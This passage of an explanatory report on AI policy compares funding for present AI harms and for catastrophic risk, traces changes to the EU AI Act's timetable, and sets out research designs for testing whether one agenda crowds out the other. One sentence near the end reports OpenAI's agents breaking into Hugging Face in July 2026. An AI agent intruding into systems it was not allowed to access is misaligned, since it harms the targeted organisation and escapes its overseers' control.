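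The best-known fund on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that plans to spend more than $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people*. That is about $100 million a year, or roughly a nineteenth of the safety donors' expected total for 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists a first round of pooled grants, with $500,000 each for groups including the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute.

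This gap is large, but it isn't evidence that money moved from one kind of harm to the other. Ford and MacArthur did not stop funding work on present harms to fund work on extinction, and the coalition announced its plans while donations for safety were growing quickly. Governments, universities and other foundations also fund work on present harms, so Humanity AI is only part of that spending. If a donor cut grants for one kind of harm and gave the money to the other, that would be evidence of crowding out.

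The funding gap could still affect policy. An organisation with twenty times the money can place more staff in ministries and answer more consultations. Its lobbying and expertise would then crowd out the less-funded side even if no donor had moved money, and neither surveys nor grant totals would show it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes binding duties on companies for both kinds of harm. Its rules on high-risk uses mainly address present harms, requiring safeguards such as risk management and human oversight when organisations use AI in hiring, credit or welfare decisions.

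The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Order 14110. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so these duties count as shared. In practice they focus more on catastrophic harms, because the code of practice that developers can follow singles out weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

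In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Part of the Act | Kind of harm | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare | Present | August 2026 | December 2027 |
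| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | Mostly present | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Shared | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | Present | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

Job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection, while the rules for frontier models stayed on schedule. The first three rows alone suggest that catastrophic risk took priority, but the amendment also banned nudification apps, a present harm that the original law had not singled out. The ban also covers AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The same pattern appeared in the United States and Britain, where governments weakened work on discrimination but strengthened work on sexual deepfakes or crime.

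The cost to business explains the pattern better than the framing does, and the number of firms each rule would burden predicts it fairly well. High-risk duties affect banks, employers, hospitals and their suppliers across the whole economy, and the technical standards these organisations needed were late. The strictest duties on general-purpose models affect a handful of developers, and few respectable companies would defend a nudification app.

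Keeping to a timetable also doesn't guarantee that anyone enforces the rules. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports that regulators can legally test frontier models, but that their small teams still lack the techniques to look for the risks that matter. It says that the EU's AI Office and its American and British counterparts need outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". Founders Pledge raises money to fill this gap, so it has some incentive to stress it. If it is right, catastrophic risk stayed in the law, but regulators did not get enough staff to enforce the rules on it.

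### How to separate framing from other causes

A programme on present harms can shrink for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In the United States, a new administration openly opposed much of the work on bias. Britain's institute stopped working on bias under a different government than the one that founded it. Chueri and Törnberg find that parties in government are more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. A party might therefore campaign for strict rules and lose interest in them after winning.

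Industry pressure is another possible cause. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often suggested that nobody could stop AI's development. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". A senator who accepts this has less reason to restrict either a biased hiring tool or a dangerous model. Companies also have reasons to worry about present harms, and Swoboda and colleagues note that their recent communications show strong concern about harms that affect their brands.

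To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare governments that differ in framing but not in the other respects. Suppose someone recorded how spending to address AI discrimination changed over three years in four groups of countries. The numbers are invented.

| Official framing of AI risk | Same government throughout | New government |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms only | +10% | −40% |
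| Both kinds of harm | +10% | −40% |

Here the new governments account for the whole decline, since spending changed by the same amount under either framing. If the lower row showed −20% and −70% instead, joint framing would be associated with a loss of 30 percentage points whether or not the government had changed, which would support crowding out. A gain in the lower row would support the view that the agendas help each other. The same table for spending on catastrophic risk, with countries that address only catastrophe in the upper row, would test whether joint framing crowds it out.

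The comparison is difficult because few countries are suitable and many governments do not publish what they spend on each kind of harm. Governments also choose their own framing, so those that mention catastrophe may differ in other ways, such as having large AI companies.

A sudden event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, may offer a better test, because it changes how much attention catastrophe gets at a time no government chose. A researcher could track the staff and money assigned to discrimination before and after that month, both at bodies that handle both kinds of harm and at equality and consumer regulators that handle only present harms. If only the bodies with both tasks cut that work, the resources probably went to loss of control. If both groups cut it equally, something else caused the cuts. Most governments set budgets a year at a time, so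 the first useful figures will come from their 2027 accounts.
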